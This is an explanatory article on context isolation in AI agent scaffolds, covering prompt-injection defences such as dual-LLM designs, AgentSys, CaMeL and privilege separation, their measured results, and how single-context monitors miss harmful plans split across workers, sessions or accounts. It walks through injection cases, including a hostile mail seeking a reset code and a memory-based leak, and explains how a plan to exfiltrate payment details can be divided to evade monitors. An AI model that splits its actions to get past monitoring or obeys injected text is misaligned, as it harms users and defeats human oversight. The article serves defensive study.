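# Context isolation in AI agent scaffolds: what it protects and what it hides from monitors

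## How agent scaffolds divide work and what monitors read

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software sends the model some text, the model responds with an action such as opening a file or running a command, and the software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends it back to the model. This software, called the agent scaffold (or sometimes the "harness"), gives the model its tools, assembles its input and controls when the loop ends. All the text available to a model when it chooses its next action is its context, and one run of a model with its own context is an instance. Many instances can share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, even if their contexts have no text in common.

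Scaffolds often use that to split a long job among several instances. An orchestrator holds the whole task and hands out parts of it to workers, which product manuals usually call subagents. Under this arrangement, called context isolation, each worker has a separate context and sees only what the scaffold explicitly passes to it. Developers mostly adopt it because it improves models' work, but it also matters for security. An outsider who deceives a worker can get little information from it. But a monitor, meaning any check that reads an agent's activity and looks for harm, can read a worker's whole record and find nothing wrong, because the information that would make it look wrong is in another instance's record.

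### One task through a scaffold

The example here is the request "find out why our invoices fail and fix it". The details mostly follow Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as described in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, and they differ in other scaffolds.

The request goes to the orchestrator. The user then adds that the failures began on Tuesday, that only foreign customers complain, and that nobody should touch the old tax module because the auditors are looking at it. The orchestrator's context now contains all of this, but no code yet.

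The orchestrator then writes a brief for a worker. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides, gives a brief four fields: objective, output, tools and boundaries. Here the objective is to find out why foreign invoices have failed since Tuesday. The output is a 200-word answer that gives the cause, its file and line, and one small fix. The tools are search and file reading, and the boundaries are to edit nothing and to stop after finding one well-supported cause. The brief omits the remark about the auditors, which seems harmless because this worker will only read.

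The worker starts with a nearly empty context, which contains its own standing instructions, the brief, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's current state. The context doesn't include the conversation or any files the orchestrator opened earlier. If the user had written the warning about the tax module in the project's instruction file, an ordinary worker would have received it, but Claude Code's built-in read-only explorer would have missed it because it skips those files to save time and money.

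The worker reads fifty files. If each is 1,500 tokens long (a token is a chunk of text, usually a little shorter than a word), 75,000 tokens enter the worker's context and none enter the orchestrator's. The worker follows two wrong leads, drops them, and finds a rounding function that someone changed on Tuesday. It returns its 200 words, which take up fewer than 300 tokens. The orchestrator's context now holds the conclusion, but not the wrong leads or the comment in the thirty-first file that casts some doubt on the conclusion. According to the UT Austin slides, source links, qualifiers and open questions tend to be lost first when one model summarizes for another.

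The scaffold terminates the first worker, and the orchestrator briefs a second one to change the rounding function. If that function is in the old tax module, only the orchestrator's context contains the reason to stop. The second worker makes the edit and reports success, and the orchestrator tells the user that invoices work again.

No running instance ever had the whole job in its context, but the stored records, read together, do contain it. A session is one continuous run of an instance, from an initially empty context to its end. (Anthropic's manual uses "session" more loosely, for an orchestrator and all its workers.) A transcript is the stored record of a session. It contains the messages, tool calls, results and, where the scaffold keeps it, the model's reasoning. Claude Code writes each worker's transcript to a separate file and deletes it after 30 days by default. The transcript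 therefore remains available after the worker finishes, and the orchestrator can resume most kinds of finished worker with their history intact.

### Four things that go by the name of isolation

Engineers call a worker "isolated" when they mean any of four things, and each can hold while another fails.

Agent scaffolds can limit what an instance may do through separate permissions, just as they limit what it has read through separate contexts. For example, an instance may be allowed to read files but not edit them. A developer can give a Claude Code worker a shorter list of tools than the orchestrator has. By default, the worker inherits the orchestrator's permission mode, the setting that decides which actions need a human's approval. When the orchestrator is in one of several more permissive modes, the scaffold ignores any stricter mode in the worker's definition. OpenAI's *Subagents*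 describes similar behavior in Codex, the company's coding agent, where a new worker takes on the approval choices the user has made during the run, even if the worker's own file sets different defaults. Permissions can also spread from a worker to the orchestrator, even though their contexts stay separate. When a background worker in Claude Code asks for approval and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the main conversation.

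A separate sandbox limits where an instance's actions take effect. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* distinguishes the sandbox, a technical boundary on file writes and network access, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. By default on a user's own machine, the operating system enforces that boundary and network access is off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. But workers under one orchestrator commonly share a sandbox. In the invoice job, both workers start in the same working directory, so the second can read anything the first writes to disk, even if the orchestrator left it out of the brief. Anthropic offers the option of giving each worker its own copy of the repository. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, isolates workers further by running each of its "managed Devins" in its own virtual machine.

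Even separate virtual machines do not isolate remote services. In *PLANARIAN*, a system for undoing agents' mistakes, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the state of these services lies outside any sandbox, so restoring a local report does not undo the database update it describes. Two invoice workers in separate virtual machines can still change the same row of a billing database.

Separate accounts give requests different identities when they reach a service. A Claude Code worker's requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so Anthropic sees the orchestrator and its workers as one customer. If both invoice workers log in to the billing database with one password, someone reading the database's log cannot tell them apart. A defender has a harder problem when one person uses two accounts to run two jobs with separate contexts, permissions and sandboxes,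 because no shared identifier connects the jobs.

A worker can also have its own files but inherit its parent's context. Claude Code, for example, can "fork" a conversation, which creates a worker that starts with the entire history so far. It can also give the fork its own copy of the repository, which keeps the fork's edits out of the user's files.

### Why developers split contexts, and why some refused

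Developers usually split work among agents for reasons unrelated to security. The most obvious is context space, since fifty files may not fit alongside everything else the orchestrator needs. A model's attention also suffers well before the context is full. A second OpenAI guide titled *Subagents* describes "context pollution", in which noisy output buries useful information, and "context rot", in which a model's performance drops as less relevant detail piles up. Splitting also saves time, since three workers on three unrelated files finish in roughly the time one file takes. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* adds gains in accuracy and memory use. It predicts that developers, who now often write fixed roles into the scaffold, will train models to create and coordinate instances as needed.

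Review is the reason that comes closest to a safety argument. An instance that wrote some code has its own justification for the code in its context, and agreeing with that justification is the easy way to continue. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* therefore recommends a reviewer that does not inherit the author's assumptions. The UT Austin slides turn the decision into a small formula. Let *p* be the chance that a second instance finds a fault the first one missed, *C* the cost of missing it and *r* the cost of the review. Delegate when

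*p* × *C* > *r*.

A review with a 5% chance of catching a fault that would take eight hours to repair is worth running if it takes less than 24 minutes of the same labor. If the reviewer reads the same account and does the same work as the author, the chance of catching the fault, *p*, falls toward zero, and so does the value of the review. According to the slides, an agent with a fresh context is also not automatically smarter.

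In June 2025 two companies published advice that looked contradictory. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* described a product in which a lead agent plans a search and workers carry it out in parallel. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, this system beat a single instance of Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. It also used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to passages of the post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. Some of the improvement, perhaps most, may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from separate contexts. Anthropic said the system was a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context or the parts depend heavily on each other, and gave most coding as an example.

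Cognition's case against splitting work among agents came from coding. Its co-founder, Walden Yan, explained it with a toy example in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). If one worker makes the background of a Flappy Bird clone and another makes the bird, the scenery may come from Mario and the bird from a third game, because each worker has only the information the orchestrator gave it. The first of Cognition's two principles, as *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes them, addresses this by calling for sharing full traces of what agents did, not just individual messages. Yan thought this would not be enough because, as the second principle states, actions carry implicit decisions. Two workers who start from identical histories and then write in parallel will settle questions of style or structure differently, and neither sees the other's choices. Yan preferred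 to run workers in sequence, each with the full record of the one before. That record eventually outgrows the context, so Cognition trained a separate model to compress it. Yan made an exception for workers that only read, though even these can return contradictory findings.

Yan offered experience but no measurements, and Anthropic measured a different kind of task, so the two accounts conflict less than they seemed to. According to LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, systems that mainly read are easier to split than systems that mainly write, and this distinction has held up best since. In the invoice job, it would favor delegating the fifty-file search but make delegating the fix more doubtful.

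Cognition has since partly changed its position. In April 2026 it wrote that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one instance at a time makes the changes. According to ZenML's summary, *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, a separate review agent catches an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. The summary gives no rate for an instance reviewing its own work, so the figures are consistent with the case for a fresh reviewer but don't show how much using a separate instance helps. Parallel writing has also grown. Willison (2026) noted in November that a "huge swarm of agents" had written an emulator of Amazon's cloud services, with 29,684 commits (saved sets of changes) in three weeks, or about 1,400 a day. Commits measure activity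 more than quality, and the work was probably easier to divide among agents because the emulator covers many distinct services.

Developers have also moved toward sharing context. Recent versions of Claude Code let the orchestrator start forks on its own by default, for jobs where any other worker would need too much background. Anthropic still advises against giving parallel workers the same file or dependent steps, and OpenAI urges care with parallel writing. Scaffolds therefore isolate contexts where that helps the work and share them where it doesn't, and defenders have to work with whichever pattern results.

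### What a monitor may judge

A per-step monitor, the narrowest kind, judges a single action with little or no history. Claude Code's auto mode comes close to this, using a classifier that evaluates each action and blocks those that look harmful. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reported that auto mode had become the default setting by August 2026. The history its classifier gets includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the model's own messages and the tool results. So a monitor's view depends on which parts of a record it receives as well as on how many records.

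A single-context monitor judges only one session's transcript. A cross-context monitor gathers material from several sessions or accounts and judges it together. It can cover an orchestrator and its workers, all the sessions of one account, or the sessions of many accounts. Even a single orchestrator can have many workers. By default, Claude Code allows twenty workers at a time and three layers of workers below the orchestrator, with no cap on the total.

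How much of the invoice job a monitor needs to see depends on where the problem starts. Suppose one of the fifty files contains a prompt injection, which is text that gets the worker to follow an outsider's instructions. The worker's transcript then includes both the injected text and what the worker did in response, so a single-context monitor can find the problem, provided it reads tool results. Isolation also helps here because the worker had only read access and a short brief, so the damage may go no further than a misleading report.

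Suppose instead that the job itself has a harmful purpose, and customers' payment details are to leave the company under cover of a repair. This can become a distributed plan, a course of action whose parts run in different contexts so that no one context shows the whole. The view a monitor needs grows with the division of the work:

| How the work is divided | Narrowest scope that shows the harm |
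|---|---|
| One worker sends the payment details out in a single command | One action |
| One worker collects the details and, many steps later, sends a file with a neutral name | One session |
| One worker collects the details and another sends the file | The orchestrator with its workers |
| One user requests the collecting on Monday and the sending on Thursday, as separate jobs | One account |
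| Two accounts each request one part | Many accounts |

When one worker collects data and another sends it, the orchestrator's transcript might be enough for a monitor, since it contains both briefs. That works only if the briefs are candid. If they mention only a "test file", only the collecting worker's transcript shows that the file holds payment details, and the monitor has to follow the file from one worker to the other. Correlation means linking records from different places because they may belong to the same activity. It is much easier when the scaffold keeps lineage, a record of which earlier data, request or instance each piece of data or action came from.

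Comparing more sessions takes more computing and also turns up more innocent pairs of workers, because many honest repairs involve one worker that reads customer records and another that sends a file somewhere. A monitor that flagged every such pair would catch the theft but also stop a good deal of ordinary accounting work. Two numbers measure this tradeoff: recall, the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags.

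An agent instance that sees less can give away or misuse less if it is deceived or misbehaves, but its transcript also shows less of any plan it is part of. How much protection does splitting the work provide, and how much of what it hides can a monitor recover by reading the instances' contexts together?

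## Experiments on isolation as a defence

The security case for context isolation depends on the claim that an instance that reads hostile text can do harm only with the information and permissions it has. This is true almost by definition for the invoice worker itself, which has a short brief and read-only tools. The claim is less certain once the worker returns its answer, because an instance with more information and more tools then acts on it.

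Isolation as a defence is older than language models. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed least privilege as a design principle, meaning that every program should run with the fewest privileges its job needs. In 2003 Niels Provos and two colleagues applied this principle to OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to a remote computer, and called the technique privilege separation. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a parent process keeps full access to the sensitive functions, while child processes without privileges have to request them through an interface. An attacker who takes over a child gets the child's own powers plus whatever the interface grants.

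OpenSSH's interface carries only a few kinds of request, so ordinary code can check each one. Two language models would most naturally exchange English, which can carry instructions, so much of the work on agents is about what to let them exchange instead.

### One hostile mail in four designs

Take an assistant that reads and sends mail for a user, Alice, who asks it to answer this morning's meeting requests. The assistant can read her calendar and her old mail, which contains a password-reset code. One of the new mails comes from an attacker and includes a line telling the assistant to send him the code. (The ingredients come from small test cases that Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses for formal proofs.)

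In a single context, the model that reads Alice's request, the calendar, the code and the hostile line can also send mail. Following the line once is enough to leak the code, and the risk recurs because the line stays in the context and the model processes it again before every later action. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this matters in tasks that take four tool calls. Injections that first appeared in the first round succeeded 60.53% of the time, against 15.38% for the second round and 5.88% for the third. The comparison groups benchmark cases by the round in which the injection first appears, so other differences between the cases may account for some of the gap.

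Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed pairing a privileged model, which has the tools but never reads outside text, with a quarantined model, which reads the mail but has no tools. Ordinary code between them stores the quarantined model's output under a name. The privileged model can use that name, for instance to show the summary to Alice, without receiving the stored text, so the hostile line never reaches the model that sends mail.

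The line can still corrupt the stored value, so Alice may get a false summary. If the privileged model uses a stored value as a reply address, the attacker may be able to choose that address. If the quarantined model receives Alice's old mail along with the new message so that it can draft a fitting answer, the draft may quote the reset code, and the scaffold will send it. Dongol proves that an agent that drafts replies this way leaks. The design also makes ordinary work awkward, since the privileged model can't identify a meeting request without receiving some information about the mail's text.

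AgentSys, Wen and colleagues' system, lets some of that information through in a set form. Before the mail arrives, the main agent lists the fields to be returned and their types, for example a yes-or-no field for "is this a meeting request" and a number for the hour. A worker then receives the raw mail, the list of fields and a short record of earlier tool calls, but not Alice's request or the conversation. The worker fills in the fields, and the main agent sees only the completed form.

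The attacker can still give a false hour, and if the form has a text field, such as the sender's name, he can insert his own text. The main agent checks that the answer parses as JSON, a common text format for structured data, but it doesn't enforce the schema's list of fields, which only guides the worker. Workers can also call tools, so a deceived worker might try to send the mail itself. AgentSys therefore adds a validator, a model that checks any worker's tool call with outside effects before it runs.

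The fourth design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. As Willison explains it, CaMeL turns the user's command into steps in a Python-like language and checks each step's inputs and outputs. Each value carries a label that records where it came from and who may have it, and an interpreter compares the labels with a policy before every tool call. The hostile line can't add a step to Alice's program. A draft that quotes the reset code inherits the code's private label, so the interpreter blocks any call that would send the draft to a stranger.

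Two problems remain in Dongol's simplified model of these labels. First, an honest reply that the quarantined model wrote with the private material in its context has the same label as a dishonest one, so the check refuses both. Second, the labels track data but not the decisions based on it. Suppose Alice's program sends "yes" or "no" depending on a quarantined answer. Both words are public and pass the check, but an attacker who controls the answer can make the choice between them depend on something private. CaMeL's stricter mode, which Dongol leaves out, aims to close this gap by also labelling values according to the decisions behind them.

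Scaffolds need labels even if a model is good at recognizing hostile mail, because text alone can't always show whether a request is legitimate. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two documents have identical wording, but one is by someone entitled to the requested action and the other is by an attacker. A deterministic check that reads only the wording must treat them alike, so it either allows the attacker's request or blocks the legitimate one. The scaffold therefore has to record separately who wrote each document, as part of its lineage.

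### How much a schema lets through

A field with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits. With eight values, that is 3 bits per call, so a thousand calls carry up to 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. Jacob and colleagues use such a field in a bug-fixing agent, where a quarantined model assigns each suspicious stretch of code one of eight roles, such as "likely contains the bug" or "tests the buggy behavior".

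The 3,000 bits are probably harmless as instructions to the privileged model, because it receives them as a thousand items from a list that the designer wrote, and nothing assembles those items into a sentence. They could still leak secrets if an attacker can observe the choices. For example, if each choice decides which of eight stock replies the assistant sends to the attacker, a 256-bit encryption key could leak in 86 calls. Restricting the answers is therefore no substitute for keeping the key out of the quarantined context.

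The smallest useful answer a subagent can return is a single bit. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), which applies several such designs to ten case studies, includes an example, summarized by Willison, in which an agent must find this month's invoices and send them to the accounting department. A separate subagent reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant. A hostile file can affect whether it is sent to accounting, but it can't change the recipient. The number of bits limits how much text gets through, but it is a poor guide to how much damage follows, because a single bit can matter a great deal if it approves a payment.

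An integer of unlimited size can encode any text, so the safety of an integer field depends on its range. Jacob and colleagues count integers as safe because a number isn't an instruction, but their shopping agent limits the range too. It reduces each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10, which together hold just under 7 bits. They also cap the length of lists so that no one can hide a message in a long one. A free-text message of 100 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, can hold up to about 657 bits, and a text field with no length limit can hold any amount.

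### What happened under attack

Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office software, and 629 attack cases in which a tool's output contains an injection. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The sanitizer in this table is a model that deletes instruction-like passages after the validator rejects a call.

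| Version | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended single agent | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| Isolation alone | 2.19% | 56.10% |
| Validator and sanitizer, no isolation | 8.62% | 62.49% |
| All three | 0.78% | 64.36% |

The second row is probably the best available evidence for context isolation in the narrow sense. Workers in that version could still call tools and there was no validator, so the drop from 30.66% to 2.19% comes from separating the contexts and restricting what the workers could return. Some of the remaining successful attacks were malicious calls that the workers made themselves.

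Ordinary performance in that row fell by about seven points. The last row suggests that the validator and sanitizer restore it, but it's hard to see why they would. Wen and colleagues point to recovery from contaminated material, but the runs in that column contained no attacks. With 97 tasks, eight points is about eight tasks, so chance may explain part of the recovery. The full system also used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent, 3.25 million against 0.82 million.

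Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, started from the 461,640 attacks on a mail assistant that participants had submitted to Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge. After filtering for success and removing duplicates, 22,899 remained. Cheng and Tsao ran these against a single agent based on gpt-5-mini in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and 649 (2.83%) worked. All their later comparisons use only those 649 attacks.

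The separated version has two agents. The reader sees the mail and can only store a summary, while the actor sees only that summary and can send mail. Two of the 649 attacks (0.31%) succeeded against it. When Cheng and Tsao used a single agent that had to write its summary as JSON, 92 attacks (14.18%) succeeded. None succeeded when they combined separation with JSON summaries.

The attack success rate against the single agent is 100% because Cheng and Tsao chose only attacks that had succeeded against it. Models don't respond identically every time, so some of the 649 attacks would probably fail if rerun against the same agent. The paper reports no such rerun, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the agents and how much from chance. Chance is unlikely to explain most of it, since 92 attacks still succeeded against the JSON-only agent, but the claimed 323-fold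 improvement is too exact. The difference between two successes and none is also too small to show that JSON adds anything once the agents are separate, and zero in 649 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

Cheng and Tsao attribute the result to a hard limit, which is that the reader has no tool for sending mail, whatever the attacker writes. But the actor does have that tool, and in the version without JSON it received free text that the reader had written after reading the attack. The actor was protected largely because the summary had lost the attack's persuasive force, which depends on model behavior and isn't guaranteed. In the version with both measures, injected content reached 63.7% of the reader's summaries, but the actor didn't act on it. The paper also doesn't report how many ordinary tasks the separated agents completed, so it doesn't show whether separation made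 them less useful.

Two sets of tests, with overlapping authors, measure how much isolation reduces performance. Type-directed privilege separation, the method of Jacob and colleagues, lets the quarantined model return numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text that the privileged model can read. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this restriction. Its Explore Agent reads everything, including what the Safe Agent has done so far, and may pass the Safe Agent a short hint about the next step, limited to 200 characters on AgentDojo and 100 elsewhere. Only the Safe Agent can act. Each cell in the table gives the figure for an ordinary single agent, then for the separated version.

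| Test | Model | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues: online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Jacob and colleagues: scheduling by mail | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Jacob and colleagues: fixing bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |
| Hu and colleagues: fixing bugs | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% → 62.5% | 97.0% → 0% |
| Hu and colleagues: AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% |
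| Hu and colleagues: customer records and finance | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% → 95.0% | 10.0% → 3.3% |
| Hu and colleagues: customer records and finance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% → 93.3% | 26.7% → 3.3% |

Separation caused no measurable loss of performance in shopping and scheduling, where a few scores or time slots contain nearly everything the privileged model needs. Bug reports are harder to condense. When Jacob and colleagues converted each report into a bug category, an estimate of the repair's size and a list of line ranges, the agent lost about a third of its successful repairs. Even this result took a lot of trial and error on a separate set of bugs.

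Hu and colleagues recovered the loss with 100 characters of English. The two teams drew different subsets from the same collection of bugs, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Hu and colleagues also ran a strict dual-LLM version, in which nothing from the bug report reached the privileged model. It fixed no bugs, since the privileged model had no way to learn what was wrong.

The zeros in the first three rows mean something different from the zero in the fourth. Jacob and colleagues designed their system so that the attacker's words can't reach the privileged model, and used one fixed injection per case study to confirm that the implementation works as designed. Twin Agent lets the attacker's words through if they fit within the length limit. Its security depends on the assumptions that short injections rarely work on strong models and that a detector, which reads every hint, will stop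 most of those that would work. Its results therefore reflect the combination of separation, the length limit, the detector and a written warning to the Safe Agent, and can't be credited to isolation alone.

These studies use CaMeL only as a baseline to compare with their own systems. On AgentDojo it stopped every attack in both groups' runs but completed about 30% of ordinary tasks, roughly half as many as the undefended agents. Hu and colleagues had cut its retries from ten to three to save compute, and gave the original result as around 35%. Teams seldom tune a baseline as carefully as their own system, so these figures probably understate CaMeL's task completion a little, though the two teams got nearly the same figure with different models.

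### Attacks that answer back

Most of these numbers come from attacks written before the defense existed. Such tests can show that a defense stops known attacks, but a real attacker will look for others. Dongol cites a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero.

Cheng and Tsao did not test adaptive attacks, but Wen and colleagues did, including some that an automated process had refined against the full AgentSys. Attack success rose from 0.78% to 2.06% overall and to 6.94% in the banking tasks. Both rates are far below the 30.66% measured without a defence, but these tests covered the full system. Nobody has reported how well isolation alone works against an attacker who knows about it.

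Hu and colleagues built an attack tailored to Twin Agent's design, and its results are the most informative about the original claim. In a separate test of the Explore Agent, the attack controlled what the agent passed on in every case. But across 232 full bug-fixing runs, the Safe Agent did what the attacker wanted in 11, or 4.7%. Malicious hints got past the detector at least once in 57 runs. In most of those, the Safe Agent checked the hint against the code and went on to look for the real bug.

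Hu and colleagues reran the 11 failures five times each, and none of the 55 runs failed again. They take this to mean that the failures are random, but still count each one as a breach. Random failures might be enough for an attacker who can file many bug reports. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, fifteen attempts would give the attacker slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once.

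In a small trial with 20 bugs, raising the hint limit from 50 to 200 characters helped the agent complete more tasks, but attacks on the Safe Agent also succeeded more often. None of these experiments used current models, which may resist short injections better or may read more into a hint.

### Answers that are false but well formed

All four designs try to stop the attacker's text from acting as an instruction, but none can stop it from supplying misleading information. A reviewer with several accounts can raise a product's median score using valid integers, and a bug report can direct the repair agent to the wrong file using a valid line number. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their threat model, which is a fair way to define a research problem, but defenders still have to deal with it.

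Isolation arguably makes this worse. If a file in the invoice job leads the first worker to blame a function that works correctly, the orchestrator sees only the worker's 200-word answer. A single agent would at least have had the contradictory evidence in its context when it decided what to edit. A second worker that reads the same misleading file may well give the same answer.

Some designs also move hostile text somewhere else without removing it. In the scheduling agent, the quarantined model writes a description of the meeting, and the scaffold copies it into the user's calendar without the privileged model ever reading it. This protects the current job, but hostile text in the description can still reach another assistant that later reads the calendar as a trusted source. Dongol makes the related point that a calendar can't be assumed to be a trusted source if it accepts invitations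 from outsiders.

### What proofs can add

Tests can't show that no attack will succeed. In November 2026 Dongol published verdicts on 25 small model agents, supported by about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs that the proof assistant Isabelle verified. The main difficulty was defining "secure". A classical definition would require that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data, so any assistant that tells people when its user is free would fail.

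Dongol instead compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks but never obeys outside text. Take two runs in which the attacker sends the same mails and only Alice's secrets differ, σ₁ in one and σ₂ in the other. If the attacker observes different things in the two runs, the agent leaks the pair (σ₁, σ₂). The real agent is *relatively secure* if

every pair it leaks is also a pair that the reference agent leaks,

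where the attacker may send the reference agent different mails. Under this definition, an injection that gets Alice's calendar doesn't count as a leak if a polite meeting request would have got it too. An injection that gets the reset code does count, because no mail makes the reference agent send it.

An injection can count as relatively secure under this definition even if it reveals an entire secret. The definition limits which secrets an attacker can distinguish, but not how many bits he gets at a time. Suppose the plan lets a stranger guess a secret once and answers "right" or "wrong". For any two secrets, some guess tells them apart, so the definition allows an injection that reveals the whole secret. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rules this case out.

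The central theorem is close to a formal statement of the claim under test. An agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if by the time it first reads outside text the scaffold has permanently revoked every tool that an injection could call. If an agent reads the mail, then a secret, and only then gives up its sending tool, an injected call can go out before the tool is revoked. One example agent is secure with only the mailbox or only web access, but leaks if it has both.

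The theorem applies only when each injection amounts to a single tool call, the model obeys on a schedule that doesn't depend on the secrets, and the attacker sees only the content and order of messages, not their timing. Of the 25 agents, ten come out secure and nine leak. For the other six, the result depends on circumstances, such as whether the attacker can see which requests the scaffold refused. Even an unconditional "secure" result often covers only the one attack written for that example.

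Two further limits matter more for agents in use. First, relative security doesn't measure lost usefulness. An assistant that gives up its sending tool when it opens the mail can't reply, but the reference agent loses the tool too, so the comparison shows no loss, and even an agent that refuses everything would pass. Second, the theory covers only agents that make their plan before reading anything untrusted. Coding agents such as Claude Code usually choose each step after seeing the last result, and Dongol leaves such agents out of scope, along with multi-agent systems and untrustworthy planners. The proofs therefore apply poorly to the most widely used scaffolds and don't protect against an orchestrator that misbehaves of its own accord.

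### Memory that outlives the session

An agent that handles emails in a loop eventually needs its tools back. Dongol shows that restoring them is safe if the agent also starts a new session with an empty context, so that no earlier email can influence it. The proof assumes that nothing carries over from earlier sessions.

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that this assumption can fail in a real product. A hostile document could get ChatGPT to store an instruction in its long-term memory. Later conversations loaded the instruction, which caused them to leak the user's messages. In Dongol's model of the case, the scaffold empties the context as it should, restores the tools, and then loads the memory as though it were part of the agent's own setup, so the hostile instruction is back in the context while the tools are available. Treating stored memory as outside text fixes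 this, because loading it then revokes the tools again. With that change the proof holds, but the agent can't use those tools in any session where it consults its memory.

Anything that one instance writes and another reads can play the same role, including files in the two invoice workers' shared working directory. None of the four experiments tested this route. All four also relied on the boundary holding, and boundaries can fail, as a sandbox at OpenAI did in 2026.

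All four experiments count successful attacks, and three also count completed tasks. None measures what a monitor could still see, which would be worth knowing because several of these designs protect a component by hiding evidence from it. In AgentSys, the validator receives Alice's request, a list of tool calls and the worker's proposed call. It never receives the raw mail, since a hostile mail might deceive it too. The main agent's context contains the completed form but none of the worker's reasoning. In the OpenClaw design, a monitor that read only the actor's transcript would find a summary and perhaps an unauthorized mail, but not the attacker's message that led to it. The reader's transcript would contain that message but no sign that any mail had been sent.

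## What theory says about a monitor with a partial view

The split evidence in Cheng and Tsao's mail assistant is one case of a general worry about single-context monitors. The worry rests on two premises:

1. Each context contains too little evidence of harm to cross the monitor's alarm threshold.
2. The monitor judges each context without consulting any other.

If both are true, no alarm goes off, however harmful the whole plan is. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), which introduced the benchmark CSTM-Bench, says that checks limited to a single session are "structurally unable to see" such a plan.

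The logic is sound, but it proves a blind spot only where both premises hold, and either can fail.

The first premise has to hold for every context in the plan, so one damning request breaks it. Whether a request is damning depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Azarafrooz gives each test scenario an "identity anchor", a short statement of the agent's job and its prohibitions. The data-pipeline agent is forbidden to write to any outside destination, so a worker that sends a file to a stranger visibly breaks the rule. But the office assistant is forbidden to send internal data outside, and a worker's transcript may not show whether the "test file" it sends contains any.

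Splitting a harmful plan across more sessions also gives the monitor more chances to catch it. If the monitor has only a 5% chance of flagging each session, independently of the others, it flags at least one session of a twenty-session plan with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. False alarms also accumulate, so a false positive rate of 1% per session triggers at least one false alarm in 18% of harmless twenty-session jobs. But independence is doubtful. If an orchestrator writes all twenty briefs in the same neutral wording, a monitor that misses one will probably miss most of the others.

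The orchestrator's transcript may state the whole plan, especially if the scaffold keeps the model's reasoning. The first premise then fails for any defender who can read the transcript, such as a company that runs the whole scaffold. A model provider may see only the workers' requests, because the orchestrator may be a person or a model running on somebody else's computer.

The second premise describes the monitor's setup, which its operator can change. The parts of a plan have to be combined somewhere before they do harm. Azarafrooz lists an agent's long-term memory, a shared file, a database row and a job queue as possible places, and a defender can watch those directly. Watching them doesn't help if someone asks hundreds of harmless questions and combines the answers outside any system the defender controls.

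### Rules that a monitor can enforce

What a monitor gains by reading more contexts depends on the rule it applies. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. He showed that such a mechanism can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
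- Once a run has broken it, no later step can put that right.
- Any run that breaks it does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens, and the record so far is enough to show when it has. The theorem shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, but not that it can enforce all of them.

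Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce it with two states, which take only one bit of memory. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on refuses every send.

In the invoice theft, one worker reads the payment details but never sends anything, and the other sends a file but has read nothing that the rule covers. A separate two-state monitor on each worker finds no violation, because each monitor sees only part of the job. If the scaffold merges the two logs in time order and runs one monitor over them, that monitor blocks the send. The theorem allows this, because Schneider lets the monitored program be anything from a single module to an entire system.

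Adding more single-context monitors wouldn't help. Schneider notes that several monitors running in parallel enforce exactly the combination of their separate rules. Suppose the company wants to let the first worker read when nobody sends, and the second worker send when nobody has read. The first monitor must then allow reading and the second must allow sending. Neither can take the other worker's actions into account, so together they also allow the theft. To prevent it, the company would need a stricter rule, such as forbidding the second worker to send at all. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one, but it may block harmless runs too. Designs that take the sending tool away from any agent that reads mail accept this trade-off.

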